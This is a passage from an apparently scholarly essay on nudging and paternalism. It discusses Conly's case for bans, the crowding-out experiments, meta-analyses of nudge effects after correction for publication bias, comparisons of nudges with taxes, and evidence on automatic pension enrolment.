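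It is also unclear whether the verdict should bind officials or only serve as a check on their own reasoning. Liscow and Markovits suggest that a regulator could depart from the verdict but would have to explain why, and a court could review the explanation. They add that an employer could hold the same kind of meeting with its own workers before setting a pension default. An employer that wanted the cheapest default would have little reason to hold one unless the law or a trade union required it.

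## The view that nudges are too weak

The critics so far want governments to steer people less than Sunstein and Thaler propose, or at least more cautiously. Others want governments to do more. The philosopher Sarah Conly accepts the evidence of human error and concludes that governments should often ban the bad option. Nick Chater and George Loewenstein, two behavioural scientists who used to design nudges, think that advocates of nudging look for the causes of social problems in the wrong place, and that nudging suits companies that want to avoid regulation.

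### Conly's case for bans

In *Against Autonomy* (2013), Conly defends coercive paternalism only when a measure meets four conditions. The measure must stop people from doing something that conflicts with their own long-term ends. It must work. Its benefits must exceed its costs, including the distress of people who resent it. It must also be the most efficient way to prevent the harm.

The first condition makes Conly a means paternalist, like Sunstein, although she would use force. A cigarette ban meets that condition for Ted, who smokes and wishes he had never started, but not for a smoker who knows the risks and thinks the pleasure is worth them. So the case for the ban depends partly on how many smokers are like Ted. A ban on alcohol would probably fail the third condition, since many people drink moderately and don't regret it. The fourth condition rules out a ban wherever a nudge would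 achieve the same result more efficiently, so Conly disagrees with Sunstein and Thaler partly about how effective nudges are.

In Jacobin's *How Much Liberty Should We Limit?* (2026), an interview about her newer book *The Limits of Liberty*, Conly says that liberties are valuable only for what they bring about. She compares them to toothpaste, which we would throw away if we had a better way to protect our teeth. She thinks the liberty to vote has very good consequences, but that some other liberties do more harm than good, and says "Losing those liberties is no loss." According to Jacobin, the restrictions she thinks justified include a ban on cigarettes, limits on restaurant portions and on how much meat people eat, and a ban on spreading "dangerous falsehoods". The restrictions on meat and falsehoods also protect other people, so Mill's harm principle wouldn't necessarily exclude them.

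Anyone who thinks that choosing for oneself matters in itself will reject Conly's premise. A reader who accepts it still has the difficult task of working out which liberties do more harm than good. Manski and Sheshinski (2023), in *The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality*, analyse a planner who wants the greatest total welfare and can either mandate an action or let people decide. In one of their cases, a choice between two treatments, the planner can see some facts about each person, such as age, while people know other things about themselves but may reason badly from them. To find out whether a mandate would do better, the planner needs a great deal of information that planners rarely have. They add that economists who study such planners should assume that the planners' rationality is limited too.

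People who are left alone aren't always free, though, because some follow strict rules they set for themselves, such as never keeping alcohol in the house. According to *Economics of paternalism*, these rules can drastically reduce a person's freedom of choice, and a law is occasionally less harmful than such a rule.

### Why leave the option open?

Experiments showing that people make predictable mistakes don't settle whether a government should stop at nudging them. Kelly makes a closely related point in *Libertarian paternalism, utilitarianism, and justice*, using the example of a cafeteria director who has to choose which dish to display first. Sea bass would be better for her customers' health, while a local egg salad would be better for the environment. She can learn from the experiments that customers will tend to take whichever dish comes first, but she needs a separate moral standard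 to decide whether to put their health above the environment.

Kelly uses this against the paternalist half of libertarian paternalism, but it applies equally to the libertarian half. The finding that people take the first dish they see is as useful to someone who wants to remove the cake as to someone who wants to move it to the back. Thaler and Sunstein once wrote that "it is usually good not to block choices". That is a reasonable belief, but it isn't a finding of behavioural economics and needs its own defence.

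Sunstein's main defence is that people differ and planners make mistakes, so some people need to be able to opt out. A simple calculation shows when this is a good reason to prefer a nudge. Suppose 100 people buy a product. For 80 of them it is a mistake, and each would be 10 units better off without it. The other 20 know what they are doing and would each lose 30 units if they couldn't buy it. A ban gains 80 × 10 = 800 and loses 20 × 30 = 600, a net gain of 200. A nudge that stopped only a quarter of the mistaken buyers, and none of the others, would also gain 200. If it stopped half of the mistaken buyers, it would gain twice as much as the ban, but if it stopped one in ten, the ban would be better.

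Conly and Sunstein could both accept this calculation but disagree about the figures. Sunstein accepts that if 99 of the 100 buyers were making a mistake, it would be hard to do better than the ban. The calculation also assumes that the nudge stops only people who are making a mistake, but a graphic picture may deter an occasional smoker who was in little danger while a heavily addicted one goes on smoking.

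### When a tax is best and when a ban is

Similarly, economists usually prefer taxes to bans because people who value a product highly can still buy it. Combe and Le Yaouanq (2026), in *Optimal Paternalistic Regulation of Markets*, use a mathematical model to study when this reasoning fails. Their planner thinks many buyers value a product more than they should, for example because they ignore its effect on their health. She can learn what a person is willing to pay, but not how much of that comes from real enjoyment and how much from short-sightedness.

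Suppose a sugary drink costs 4 to supply, and Ann would pay 5 for it, Ben 6 and Cal 9. A planner may think it is really worth only 2 to Ann, 3 to Ben and 6 to Cal. Each of them overvalues it by 3, but Cal, who wants it most, also benefits most. On this view only Cal should buy it, because only Cal values it at more than it costs to supply once the overvaluation is removed. A tax of 3 raises the price to 7, so only Cal buys it.

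If the product is a form of gambling, the planner may think it is worth 5 to Ann, who enjoys an occasional bet, 3 to Ben, and only 1 to Cal, who can't stop. Now only Ann should buy it, but Ben and Cal will pay any price Ann will pay, so a tax drives Ann away first and leaves Cal. At the untaxed price of 4, the planner counts a gain of 1 for Ann and losses of 1 for Ben and 3 for Cal, a net loss of 3. At a price of 7 only Cal buys, and the net loss is still 3. A ban brings the loss to zero, so it is the best policy here, even though the planner has no objection to Ann's betting.

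In general, Combe and Le Yaouanq find that a tax is best when the planner trusts how willingness to pay ranks people, even if she thinks everyone is willing to pay too much. When she sees a high willingness to pay as a sign of bias, as she might with opioids or high-cost loans, rationing or a ban may be best. If the good is scarce, for example, she can set one price and allocate it by lottery, so that Ann has the same chance as Cal. The same reasoning applies to sellers, since a planner may suspect that the people most willing to sell a kidney cheaply are the poorest and most desperate.

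The model also shows when nudges are useful alongside stronger measures. If the planner can correct people's demand for sugary drinks with a tax, correcting their judgement too would add nothing. But with gambling, a warning that lowered Cal's willingness to pay to 1 and Ben's to 3 would allow the planner to lift the ban, and at a price of 4 only Ann would bet, which no tax or ban could achieve. Researchers who judged the warning only by its effect on average behaviour would miss this benefit, which comes from changing who bets.

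Combe and Le Yaouanq take the planner's opinion of people's motives as given. If she wrongly believes that keen gamblers are addicts, a ban will still be optimal in their model. To use the model, Conly would therefore have to investigate, for each product, whether the people who want it most are also the most mistaken about it. Researchers could learn something about this by informing a random group of buyers about the product, as Allcott and Knittel did with cars, and seeing whether the keenest ones lose interest. This wouldn't work for someone like Cal, who may already know that he should stop.

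### Individuals and systems

Conly and Sunstein both start from the mistakes individuals make. Chater and Loewenstein (2023), in *The i-frame and the s-frame*, argue that this starting point is the problem. They distinguish the individual frame, in which we explain a problem by people's thoughts and behaviour, from the system frame, in which we explain it by rules, norms and institutions. Calorie labels belong to the individual frame and a sugar tax to the system frame. Chater and Loewenstein now believe it was a mistake to focus most of their own policy research on individuals.

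Obesity is one of Chater and Loewenstein's main examples. Behavioural scientists often attribute it to present bias, but obesity rates have changed over time and differ between places, and there is no evidence that present bias varies in the same way. People who migrate often come to resemble their new neighbours in weight. They conclude that the cause is the food system rather than individual weakness.

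That conclusion is a little too strong. A weakness that never changes can't explain why obesity rose, but it may explain why a new supply of cheap, sugary food harmed people instead of just giving them more choice. Chater and Loewenstein partly accept this, since they say food companies design products to exploit an evolved taste for sugar and fat. This makes their account close to Sunstein's idea of a behavioural market failure. The remaining dispute is whether to help people resist the products or to change what companies sell and at what price.

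Their discussion of pensions compares systems more directly. Until the 1980s, most American companies paid retired workers a predictable pension. Companies then found it cheaper to give workers individual accounts and let them decide how much to save and how to invest. Half of American families now have no retirement savings. Australia once had even lower retirement savings than the United States, but it has become one of the countries best prepared for retirement since it made saving compulsory, required large contributions from employers and workers, and forbade almost all early withdrawals. In the United States, automatic enrolment can't help people whose employers offer no plan.

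The Australian example is good evidence that compulsion raises savings, but weaker evidence that it makes everyone better off, because a low-paid worker who needed the money for rent at 30 also ends up with a larger pension. An employee enrolled by default can opt out in a bad year. Sunstein has this sort of difference between people in mind, although a government could also deal with it by exempting low earners or making the employer pay more.

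Chater and Loewenstein also argue that companies promote the individual frame to protect themselves. In the early 2000s the oil company BP popularised the personal "carbon footprint" with an online calculator, which nearly 300,000 people completed in 2004. The calculator encouraged people to think of climate change as a matter of their own heating and travel. In *The i-frame and the s-frame* they describe a similar tactic with litter. Drinks and packaging companies founded and paid for the Keep America Beautiful campaign, whose best-known advertisement used the slogan "People start pollution. People can stop it." Meanwhile, the industry lobbied against packaging laws. A ban on plastic bags in San Jose, California, reduced the number found in storm drains by 89 per cent, but ten American states have passed laws stopping their towns and cities from imposing such bans.

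These cases show that companies expected to benefit from talk of individual responsibility. They don't show how much difference it made, since the companies were also lobbying hard. Nudges aren't to blame for the idea of individual responsibility either. Keep America Beautiful began in the 1950s, half a century before *Nudge*, and Chater and Loewenstein describe behavioural scientists only as unwitting helpers.

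They make a better case against particular nudges that cannot do what people hope. Most Swiss households whose supplier enrols them in a green electricity tariff stay in it for years, but this doesn't immediately make the country's electricity any cleaner. The supplier allocates existing green power to them, so other customers get less of it. The nudge could still cut emissions if it raised the price of green power enough to attract investment, although a higher price would also drive customers away from the tariff.

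Chater and Loewenstein make their case to general readers in their 2026 book, *It's On You*. The publisher is blunter than they were in their earlier article, saying that nudges "rarely work, and divert us from policies that do". *After Nudging*, a hostile review in The Daily Economy, compares the two to religious converts and accuses them of trusting only in government dictates. That accusation doesn't fit the earlier article, in which they say that many system-wide policies fail or backfire and that research on individuals should continue.

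In a 2025 research agenda with Connolly, they proposed that behavioural scientists should help to design, introduce and explain laws instead of adjusting the choices that existing laws leave to people. They argued, for instance, that a pension reform should not ask people to pick their own investments, because few people know enough and teaching them is virtually impossible. Gigerenzer would disagree that teaching is so hard. The agenda also draws on research showing that people adapt to new conditions faster than they expect. Many people opposed compulsory seat belts and smoking bans at first but soon accepted them. This weakens one objection to Conly, since the distress a ban causes may be short-lived. But it brings back the difficulty with the own-lights standard, because people may also get used to a bad ban.

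### Whether nudges reduce support for stronger policies

A government can adopt both a calorie label and a sugar tax, so the label's weakness is a reason to oppose it only if the label makes the tax less likely. Chater and Loewenstein believe that nudges do have this effect, called crowding out. Some of their evidence is remote from politics, such as the finding that people can see an ambiguous picture in only one way at a time. The most relevant evidence comes from experiments by David Hagmann, Emily Ho and Loewenstein.

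*The Hidden Cost of Nudging* recounts that Thaler complained in 2017 that the only support anyone offered for crowding out was a newspaper article by Loewenstein and a colleague. Hagmann and Ho read this and thought the question was easy to test. They asked people whether they would introduce a tax of $40 on each ton of carbon emissions. Some considered only the tax, while others could also choose a nudge that enrolled households in green electricity unless they opted out, either alongside the tax or instead of it. In later experiments everyone considered both policies, but the order varied, and some people considered a pension default and an increase in the tax that pays for state pensions.

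| Participants and policies | Support for the tax when it was the only option or came first | Support for the tax when a nudge was also available or came first |
|---|---|---|
| General public, carbon tax and green electricity nudge | 70% | 55% |
| General public, carbon tax described as costly, and green electricity nudge | 45% | 26% |
| General public, carbon tax described as costly, and unrelated pension nudge | 44% | 44% |
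| General public, pension tax and pension nudge | 59% | 41% |
| Graduates of a public policy school, carbon tax and green electricity nudge | 76% | 59% |
| Graduates of a public policy school, pension tax and pension nudge | 64% | 54% |

The third row makes it unlikely that people simply disliked choosing two policies at once, because they gave up the tax only when the nudge dealt with the same problem. The policy graduates, more than half of whom had worked in jobs that influenced policy, showed the same effect, and on average they even rated the green electricity nudge as slightly more effective than the carbon tax. In some of the comparisons, though, including the one in the last row, the drop was small enough to be due to chance.

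In the last experiment, 70 per cent of people supported the tax when it came first, and 60 per cent did when the nudge came first. When the researchers explained that the nudge would have only a small effect on emissions, 72 per cent supported the tax. About four in five people still supported the nudge.

Other research also points towards crowding out, but less clearly. In Japan, Seth Werfel found that households randomly chosen to report what they had done to save energy were then less supportive of a carbon tax, though nobody had nudged them. Chater and Loewenstein also cite an analysis by Maki and colleagues that combined many studies of environmentally friendly behaviour. Encouraging one such behaviour made people more likely to say they intended to do others, but it slightly reduced their support for policies.

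In *How to encourage pro-environmental behaviors without crowding out public support*, Raimi (2021) reviews this research and finds that crowding out is often small and that governments can avoid it. They can be honest about how little a nudge will achieve, encourage behaviour that people see as related to the policy, and present the nudge and the policy as steps towards the same goal. Nudges that appeal to the environment sometimes increase support for environmental policies, whereas nudges that appeal to saving money on bills can reduce it.

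In November 2026 Sunstein wrote that there is "no reliable evidence" that nudges crowd out or distract from stronger measures, and that he has never seen it happen in North America or Europe. He was answering critics such as Trevor Jackson, who had written in the *New York Review of Books* that the United States lost a decade in which it did nothing meaningful about climate change or inequality, "but a lot of calorie counts got displayed". Sunstein replied that the White House office he ran issued more than 2,000 regulations during his tenure, including strict rules on emissions and workplace safety, and that most of the regulations had nothing to do with nudging. He added that nobody thinks governments should only nudge, and that one can support both graphic warnings and high taxes on cigarettes.

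The regulations are a good answer to Jackson. But the claim that nobody sees nudges as a replacement overlooks some politicians. The year before he became prime minister, David Cameron said in a talk that behavioural economics could change people's behaviour in ways that "all the bullying" by governments could not. Sunstein also compares the worry about crowding out to objecting to aspirin because it distracts people from preventing headaches. The comparison assumes there is no distraction, which is the point in dispute.

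Sunstein's claim about the evidence is too strong if it covers the experiments, which found the effect repeatedly, with two different taxes and among people with experience of policy. It is much closer to the truth if it concerns what governments do. The participants answered questions about imaginary policies minutes after reading about them, and nobody has shown that a real nudge made a real tax lose its majority. Schwaiger, Holzknecht and colleagues (2025), who are running a project with 55 studies on how behavioural interventions affect support for climate policy, still describe the evidence on policy support as scarce. Sunstein's own experience as an official can't settle the matter either, because officials don't see the rules that nobody proposed.

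Whitman argues the opposite, that mild policies are a slippery slope to harsher ones. Smoking is a difficult case for both theories. Governments have used warnings, taxes and bans on smoking in public places together for decades, so the warnings evidently didn't prevent the stronger measures. But most governments have stopped short of the complete ban that Conly wants, and Sunstein thinks that is simply because most people oppose it.

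## How much nudges change behaviour

Defenders and critics of nudging both need to know how much nudges change behaviour, because a nudge with no effect neither helps people nor threatens their autonomy. If a reminder leads 2 more employees in every 100 to join a pension plan, the other 98 do what they would have done anyway. If a new default leads 50 more to join, whoever wrote the form has decided the outcome for half the staff, and it is fair to ask how freely they chose. Effect size also matters to the argument over bans, since Conly would ban a product only where nothing milder would work as efficiently.

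### Effect sizes and publication bias

Researchers usually compare the effects of nudges in different settings, such as pensions and cafeterias, using Cohen's d. This is the difference between the averages of the nudged group and a comparison group, divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much people differ from one another. If workers save 6 per cent of their pay on average, with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, a nudge that raises the average to 7 per cent has an effect of 1/4, or 0.25. If behaviour follows a bell curve, a nudge with no effect leaves 50 per cent of the nudged group above the comparison group's average. An effect of 0.04 raises that to about 52 per cent, and an effect of 0.43 raises it to about 67 per cent.

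Publication bias is the tendency for studies with clear positive results to be published more often than others. Researchers and journals prefer statistically significant results, meaning results that chance alone would rarely produce. In a small study, only a large estimate can be significant. So if a nudge has a small effect, the small studies that get published are mostly those that overestimated it by chance, and the average published estimate will be too high. Statisticians can look for signs of this bias, such as much larger effects in small studies than in big ones, but to correct for it they have to make assumptions about the unpublished results.

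### The dispute of 2022

In *The effectiveness of nudging*, Mertens, Herberz and colleagues (2021) combined 447 effects from 212 publications in a meta-analysis. They reported an average effect of 0.45 standard deviations, later corrected to 0.43, and called it small to medium. The statistician Andrew Gelman, quoted in Collins's *How big is the effect of a nudge?* (2022), replied that "it's huge", and that such little interventions could not plausibly shift people by half a standard deviation. Mertens and colleagues had found publication bias, but they thought it moderate and based their conclusions on the average that was not adjusted for it. They estimated that the adjusted effect would be 0.31 if the bias was moderate and 0.08 if it was severe.

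That July, Maier, Bartoš and colleagues reanalysed the same data in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (2022). They averaged the results of many models of how publication bias might work, giving most weight to the models that best predicted the data. The average effect fell to 0.04, or to 0.11 when they kept only the most precise estimate from each study.

Their title overstates their results. They used a Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data. In the main analysis, the data were about equally likely whether or not nudges had any average effect. In the analysis of the most precise estimates, the data favoured an effect by about three to one. That is weak evidence for a small effect, not evidence that nudges do nothing.

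Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, tried three other corrections for publication bias and got averages of -0.01, 0.07 and 0.08, but they were more interested in how much the effects varied. If the bias was severe, 95 per cent of the effects would lie within 1.00 of the average in either direction, so some nudges would work extremely well and others would badly backfire. The bias itself may have caused much of this variation, though. The research-methods blog Data Colada objected to averaging such different studies at all. Maier and colleagues agreed in their *Rejoinder*, on the blog Bayesian Spectacles, that the variation was important.

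### Everything two nudge units tried

*RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) uses the complete trial records of two of the largest American nudge units, so it needs no correction for missing results. One unit worked with federal agencies, and the other, a branch of the Behavioural Insights Team, worked mainly with cities. The paper excludes trials that did not fit its comparison, such as those with financial incentives, which leaves 126 randomised trials covering 23 million people. Most of the nudges were letters or emails, such as a letter encouraging members of the armed forces to re-enrol in a retirement savings plan.

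On average, these nudges raised the share of people who did what the unit wanted by 1.4 percentage points, from about 17 per cent. In 26 academic papers on nudges, the average rise was 8.7 points, from 26 per cent. One of these papers reported that telling shoppers that organic and ordinary bananas cost the same raised the organic share from 25 to 76 per cent. Data Colada noted that the researchers had not assigned shoppers to the two conditions at random, and calculated that dropping this paper lowers the academic average to 6.4 points.

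Sample size helps explain much of the gap between academic and nudge-unit results. In an earlier version of the paper, DellaVigna and Linos (2020) reported that the typical academic nudge reached 484 people and the typical nudge-unit one 10,006. A study of 484 people can reliably detect only effects of 6.3 points or more, which implies that an estimate must reach about 4.4 points to be statistically significant. A nudge with a true effect of 1.4 points would pass that threshold only if chance made its effect look three times as large. In the published version, DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70 per cent of the gap to selective publication, made worse by small samples. Most of the rest comes from differences in the nudges, since academics more often dealt with people face to face or changed how a choice was set up.

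A rise from 17.2 to 18.6 per cent is equivalent to a d of about 0.05 under the usual conversion for yes-or-no outcomes, close to Maier and colleagues' 0.04. This agreement is reassuring because the two results come from different data and only one depends on guesses about unpublished studies. But the nudge-unit figure applies much better to letters and emails than to defaults, because institutional constraints largely kept the units from changing defaults, and DellaVigna and Linos left the one trial that did so out of their main analysis.

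An extra letter or email also costs almost nothing. If a million people receive one, an effect of 1.4 percentage points is 14,000 people, which may be worthwhile. But people often expect a larger effect. When DellaVigna and Linos asked people to predict the result, the median guess was 4 points, although those who worked on nudges professionally guessed 1.95.

### Estimates since 2022

Later reviews mostly agree that the corrected averages are small. *A Meta-Meta-Analysis of Behavior Change Interventions* (Kaiser, Kloidt and colleagues, 2025) combined 269 meta-analyses covering 6,327 trials. The average effect was 0.173 before correction and 0.063 after, though this includes financial incentives and boosts as well as nudges. Messages about what other people do, like the letters telling late taxpayers that most of their peers pay on time, did worse. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of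 the effectiveness of social norms messaging*, which covers 89 health studies, found a small positive effect that disappeared after correction.

Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues (2026), in *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change*, estimated a 98 per cent probability that such interventions have an average effect of exactly zero. Most of the interventions gave people information, appealed to them or compared them with others. The researchers classed only 11 of the 144 estimates as nudges, and the corrected effect for those was 0.17, with a range from zero to 0.45. The overall result depends on the type of correction. When the researchers dropped the models that treat larger effects in smaller studies as a sign of bias, the evidence no longer favoured either an effect or no effect.

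Two papers from September 2026 reanalysed the data of Mertens and colleagues. *Does p-Hacking Mitigate or Exacerbate the Effects of Publication Bias?* (2026) allows for both selective publication and p-hacking, the practice of trying different analyses until one gives a significant result. It estimates an average effect of 0.171, well above Maier and colleagues' figure. It also suggests that p-hacking made the published record less misleading, because it let some modest estimates reach significance when otherwise only very large ones would have.

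The other analysis, Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026), disputes an assumption behind the near-zero averages. The standard corrections assume that the true effects of different nudges form a symmetrical bell curve. Because 91 per cent of published estimates are positive and many are close to zero, the corrections imply that a matching set of negative results went unpublished. Replication Index points out that the same pattern would appear if most nudges had tiny positive effects, a few had large ones, and hardly any backfired. We can't tell from the published data which explanation is right. Using only the positive results, Replication Index estimates an average effect of 0.37 after correction, with a range from 0.14 to 0.60.

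This is a good reason not to conclude that nudges never work. But an official about to send a letter doesn't know whether her nudge will be one of the positive ones, so the nudge units' complete record is a better guide for her than the figure of 0.37.

### Nudges measured against prices

The value of a small effect also depends on what else a government could do. List and colleagues gathered 1,289 estimates from 610 studies of nudges and price changes in five markets. They estimated the size of the tax or subsidy that would change behaviour as much as the average nudge, and called this the equivalent price change.

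In the electricity market, the typical nudge is a report comparing a household's consumption with its neighbours'. The average nudge reduced consumption by 4.75 per cent. The price elasticity of demand was 0.45, meaning a 1 per cent price rise reduces consumption by 0.45 per cent. Using unrounded figures, List and colleagues calculate that matching the nudge would take a price rise of 10.7 per cent, about 1.4 cents per kilowatt-hour in the United States. In *Nudge or tax?*, Harford (2026) quotes Matthias Rodemeier, one of the four economists, on how hard it would be to win public support for such a rise. Harford adds that Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced a cut in the tax on electricity bills as one of his first policies.

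| Market | Average effect of a nudge | Price elasticity | Equivalent price change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 4.75% less used | 0.45 | 10.7% tax |
| Cigarettes | about 14% less bought | 0.49 | 28.1% tax |
| Flu vaccination | 34.79% more people vaccinated | 0.33 | 104.2% subsidy |
| Water | 6.53% less used | 0.38 | 17.3% tax |
| Alcohol | 19.10% less drunk | 0.57 | 34.2% tax |

On these figures, the average flu nudge has a slightly larger effect than making the vaccine free. The flu row is the least certain because it rests on only nine estimates of how people respond to price.

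All the equivalent price changes depend on the estimated size of the nudge effects, which publication bias can inflate. List and colleagues found signs of this bias in the studies of electricity, cigarettes and flu vaccination. They corrected for it by giving each insignificant result 1.64 times the weight of a significant one, and most of their figures hardly changed. This correction is mild, given that DellaVigna and Linos estimated in 2020 that academic trials without a significant result had only about a tenth of the usual chance of being published. Hardaker and colleagues applied a much stronger correction and found average effects close to zero for energy and water saving. The equivalent price change shrinks in proportion to the effect, so if electricity nudges really save 2 per cent, they have the same effect as a 4.4 per cent tax.

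### Cheaper per unit, smaller in total

List and colleagues also compared each policy's gain per dollar with its total gain. For taxes, they counted the money consumers pay as the cost. The total gain is the benefit to consumers of making fewer mistakes plus the benefit to everyone else of less pollution, infection or drunk driving.

| Market | Change per dollar, nudge | Change per dollar, tax or subsidy | Total yearly gain, nudge | Total yearly gain, best tax or subsidy |
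|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity (per household) | 0.10% | 0.03% | $104 | $744 |
| Cigarettes (per smoker) | 1.03% | 0.02% | $104 | $69 |
| Flu vaccination (per person) | 7.16% | 1.68% | $28 | $61 |
| Water (per household) | 0.46% | 0.09% | $23 | $26 |
| Alcohol (per drinker) | 0.38% | 0.11% | $196 | $278 |

Nudges are cheaper per unit of change in all five markets, but taxes and subsidies give larger total gains in every market except cigarettes. For electricity, their total gain is about seven times larger than that of nudges. Harford compares nudges to draught excluders, which may save many times what they cost but won't warm a house as much as new windows.

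The electricity comparison sets an ordinary nudge against the best tax in the model, which is 20 cents per kilowatt-hour and would raise the price from 13 cents to 33. If an 11 per cent rise is hard to get accepted, a tax that large is unrealistic. A smaller tax would gain less. By List and colleagues' formula, a 2-cent tax would gain about $141 per household, and a tax of about 1.5 cents would only match the nudge. However, the totals don't subtract the cost of running the nudges, which averaged about $54 per household for electricity. So the result gives some support to Chater and Loewenstein's complaint about governments that nudge instead of taxing, but less than "seven times" suggests.

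Most of the advantage of taxes also comes from reducing harm to others rather than from paternalism. About 19 cents of the 20-cent electricity tax are for the damage that carbon emissions do to other people, and $153 of the best flu-shot subsidy of $196 is for protecting others from infection. In the model, a nudge that fully corrects people's mistakes does nothing further about harm to others. A tax can cover that harm, but it charges everyone the same, so it is too high for people who make small mistakes and too low for people who make big ones. The nudge is therefore better when mistakes vary a lot and the harm to others is small. Cigarettes are an example, since their estimated harm to others is only $0.68 per pack. If the aim is only to help people avoid their own mistakes, a nudge that fully corrects them always does at least as well as a tax.

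That conclusion depends on the assumption that nudges correct mistakes completely. If a cigarette warning has the same effect as a 28 per cent tax, List and colleagues infer that smokers had been overvaluing cigarettes by 28 per cent of the price and that the warning removed the whole error. Meta-analyses can't test this assumption, because a small mistake that a nudge fully corrects and a large one that it partly corrects can produce the same change in behaviour.

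In experiments reported in 2025, Hunt Allcott and colleagues directly measured how much nudges reduce people's average mistake. Fuel-economy labels removed about 44 per cent of it, and warnings on sugary drinks removed about 17 per cent. List and colleagues recalculated their own results with these figures and a range of others. Taxes and subsidies still beat nudges in the four markets where they had led, and taxes now beat nudges for cigarettes too. All of these calculations assume that the average nudge moves people towards a better choice.

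Whether a nudge helps also depends on existing policies. American cigarette taxes average $3.01 per pack, almost exactly the model's best rate of $3.00. At the current tax rate, another nudge would make things worse by about $6 per smoker a year, because it would push smoking below the model's best level and reduce tax revenue.

### Defaults, information and reminders

The effects of nudges vary widely by type, which an average across all nudges doesn't show. Mertens and colleagues sorted nudges into three groups. The first provides information, such as labels or comparisons with neighbours. The second changes the structure of the choice, for example by setting a default or making an option easier to reach. The third offers help such as reminders and commitments.

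| Type of nudge | Average effect before correction | After correction | After correction, most precise estimates only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Structure | 0.58 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| Assistance | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Maier and colleagues found strong evidence against an average effect for information nudges and moderate evidence against one for assistance nudges. The evidence on structure nudges was inconclusive, and their true average effect could be anywhere from zero to about 0.4.

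Research on food has found the same pattern. Busch (2026), in *Small on average*, reports on a meta-analysis of 110 studies in which changing defaults or what was available consistently worked better than information campaigns and labels. *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* describes an earlier one in which making healthy food easier to get worked better than nutrition labels or attractive graphics. Szaszi and colleagues, who expected little from nudges in general, named defaults as an exception. Defaults can have a large effect, as the gap of 55 percentage points between New Jersey and Pennsylvania in car insurance choices shows. Drivers in the two states may have differed in other ways, but probably not enough to explain a gap that large.

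Reminders can still work well when forgetting is the problem. In List and colleagues' breakdown by type, reminders raised flu vaccination by 115 per cent, appointments that patients had to cancel by 105 per cent, and information by 69 per cent. List and colleagues say that most of the flu nudges were of these three kinds, which is hard to reconcile with the overall average of 35 per cent. The order of the effects is therefore safer to rely on than their sizes. For cigarettes, information did best, reducing smoking by about 10 per cent, compared with 4 per cent for feedback.

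The nudges with the largest effects are often the ones that critics object to most. Labels and appeals leave people in control of their choices but usually change little. Defaults can change a great deal, and they have the strongest evidence of an effect, but they are also the most open to the complaint about control. Even so, a large effect doesn't prove that people lost control of their choice. The Pennsylvania drivers who kept the full right to sue probably included some who wanted it, some who didn't much care, and some who never read the form, and we can't tell from the figures how many there were of each.

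## Whether people who are nudged end up better off

Under Sunstein and Thaler's test, a nudge must not only change people's behaviour but also leave them better off as they themselves judge it. Few studies check whether people end up better off. Allcott and Kessler (2019), in *The Welfare Effects of Nudges*, observe that people often call a nudge a success if it changes behaviour a lot at little cost, and rarely work out all its benefits and costs. Automatic enrolment in pensions is the best place to apply the test, because defenders of nudging often cite it and researchers have now followed enrolled workers for years.

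### The first year of automatic enrolment

On 1 April 1998, a large American health care and insurance company began to enrol all new employees in its retirement savings plan. Until then, employees who wanted to join had to fill in a form or make a phone call, decide how much of their pay to contribute, and choose among nine investment funds. Under the new system, the company put 3 per cent of a new employee's pay into a money market fund, a very safe investment with low returns, unless the employee chose otherwise. *The Power of Suggestion* (Madrian and Shea, 2000) compared people hired before and after the change.

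In 2003 Sunstein and Thaler reported that automatic enrolment raised initial enrolment from 49 to 86 per cent. The 49 per cent describes earlier employees who had been at the company for 15 to 27 months, while the 86 per cent describes new ones who had been there for 3 to 15. Only 37 per cent of an earlier group had joined by that same stage, so the default's effect was even larger than they said. They also wrote that less than 1 per cent of earlier employees had chosen the 3 per cent rate, but that figure is for people who chose both the 3 per cent rate and the money market fund. About one in ten earlier participants contributed 3 per cent, compared with 76 per cent of participants under the default.

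The default raised saving among people who would otherwise have saved nothing. But Madrian and Shea estimated that about 12 per cent of the new employees were contributing the default 3 per cent but would have joined anyway and chosen a different rate without it. Most earlier participants had chosen 6 per cent or more. The average contribution among participants fell from 7.4 to 4.4 per cent of pay. Participation more than doubled, from 37 to 86 per cent, but the average contribution across all employees, counting non-participants as zero, rose only from 2.7 per cent of pay (0.37 × 7.4) to 3.8 per cent (0.86 × 4.4).

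The default fund also slowed the growth of savings. New employees put 80 per cent of their contributions into the money market fund, whereas earlier ones had put about 70 per cent into shares, which usually grow faster over a working life. *For Better or for Worse* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2001) found that, on average in its sample, low default contribution rates and cautious default funds roughly cancelled out the gains from higher participation. The people who saved least still gained, because far fewer of them ended up outside the plan.

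Sunstein and Thaler believed that most employees would want to join a retirement plan if they thought about it and "did not lose the enrollment form". There is some evidence for this. According to NBER's *Influencing Retirement Savings Decisions with Automatic Enrollment and Related Tools*, 68 per cent of workers at one large employer said in a 2001 survey that they saved too little. That supports helping people to save, but not a default of 3 per cent for everyone. A worker who thinks she saves too little has good reason to complain about a default that led her to save 3 per cent when she would otherwise have picked 6.

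### What is left after several years

Workers who aren't enrolled automatically tend to catch up by joining later or contributing more. In *Default Options and Retirement Saving Dynamics*, Choukhmane (2025) used records from more than 100 American pension plans and a British survey that follows the same people over time. He found that automatic enrolment had large effects after 12 months, as earlier studies had, but that these had shrunk by 36 months, when the average increase in saving was modest.

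Catching up also changes what we should infer when people keep a default. Many workers gave up large benefits rather than opt out, so earlier researchers calculated that opting out must feel to them like losing thousands of dollars. But a worker who can save more next year loses little by doing nothing this year. In Choukhmane's model, an opt-out cost of about $250 is enough to explain workers' behavior. This supports Rizzo and Whitman, who warned that people correct themselves in ways that outsiders miss.

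People also change jobs, so Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024), in *Smaller than We Thought*, estimated how much each employee would still have in the retirement system after leaving the company. They then calculated the constant contribution rate that would have produced the same amount. They studied nine companies that introduced automatic enrolment, automatic yearly increases in contributions, or both, and compared 62,430 people hired in the year after the change with 55,937 hired in the year before.

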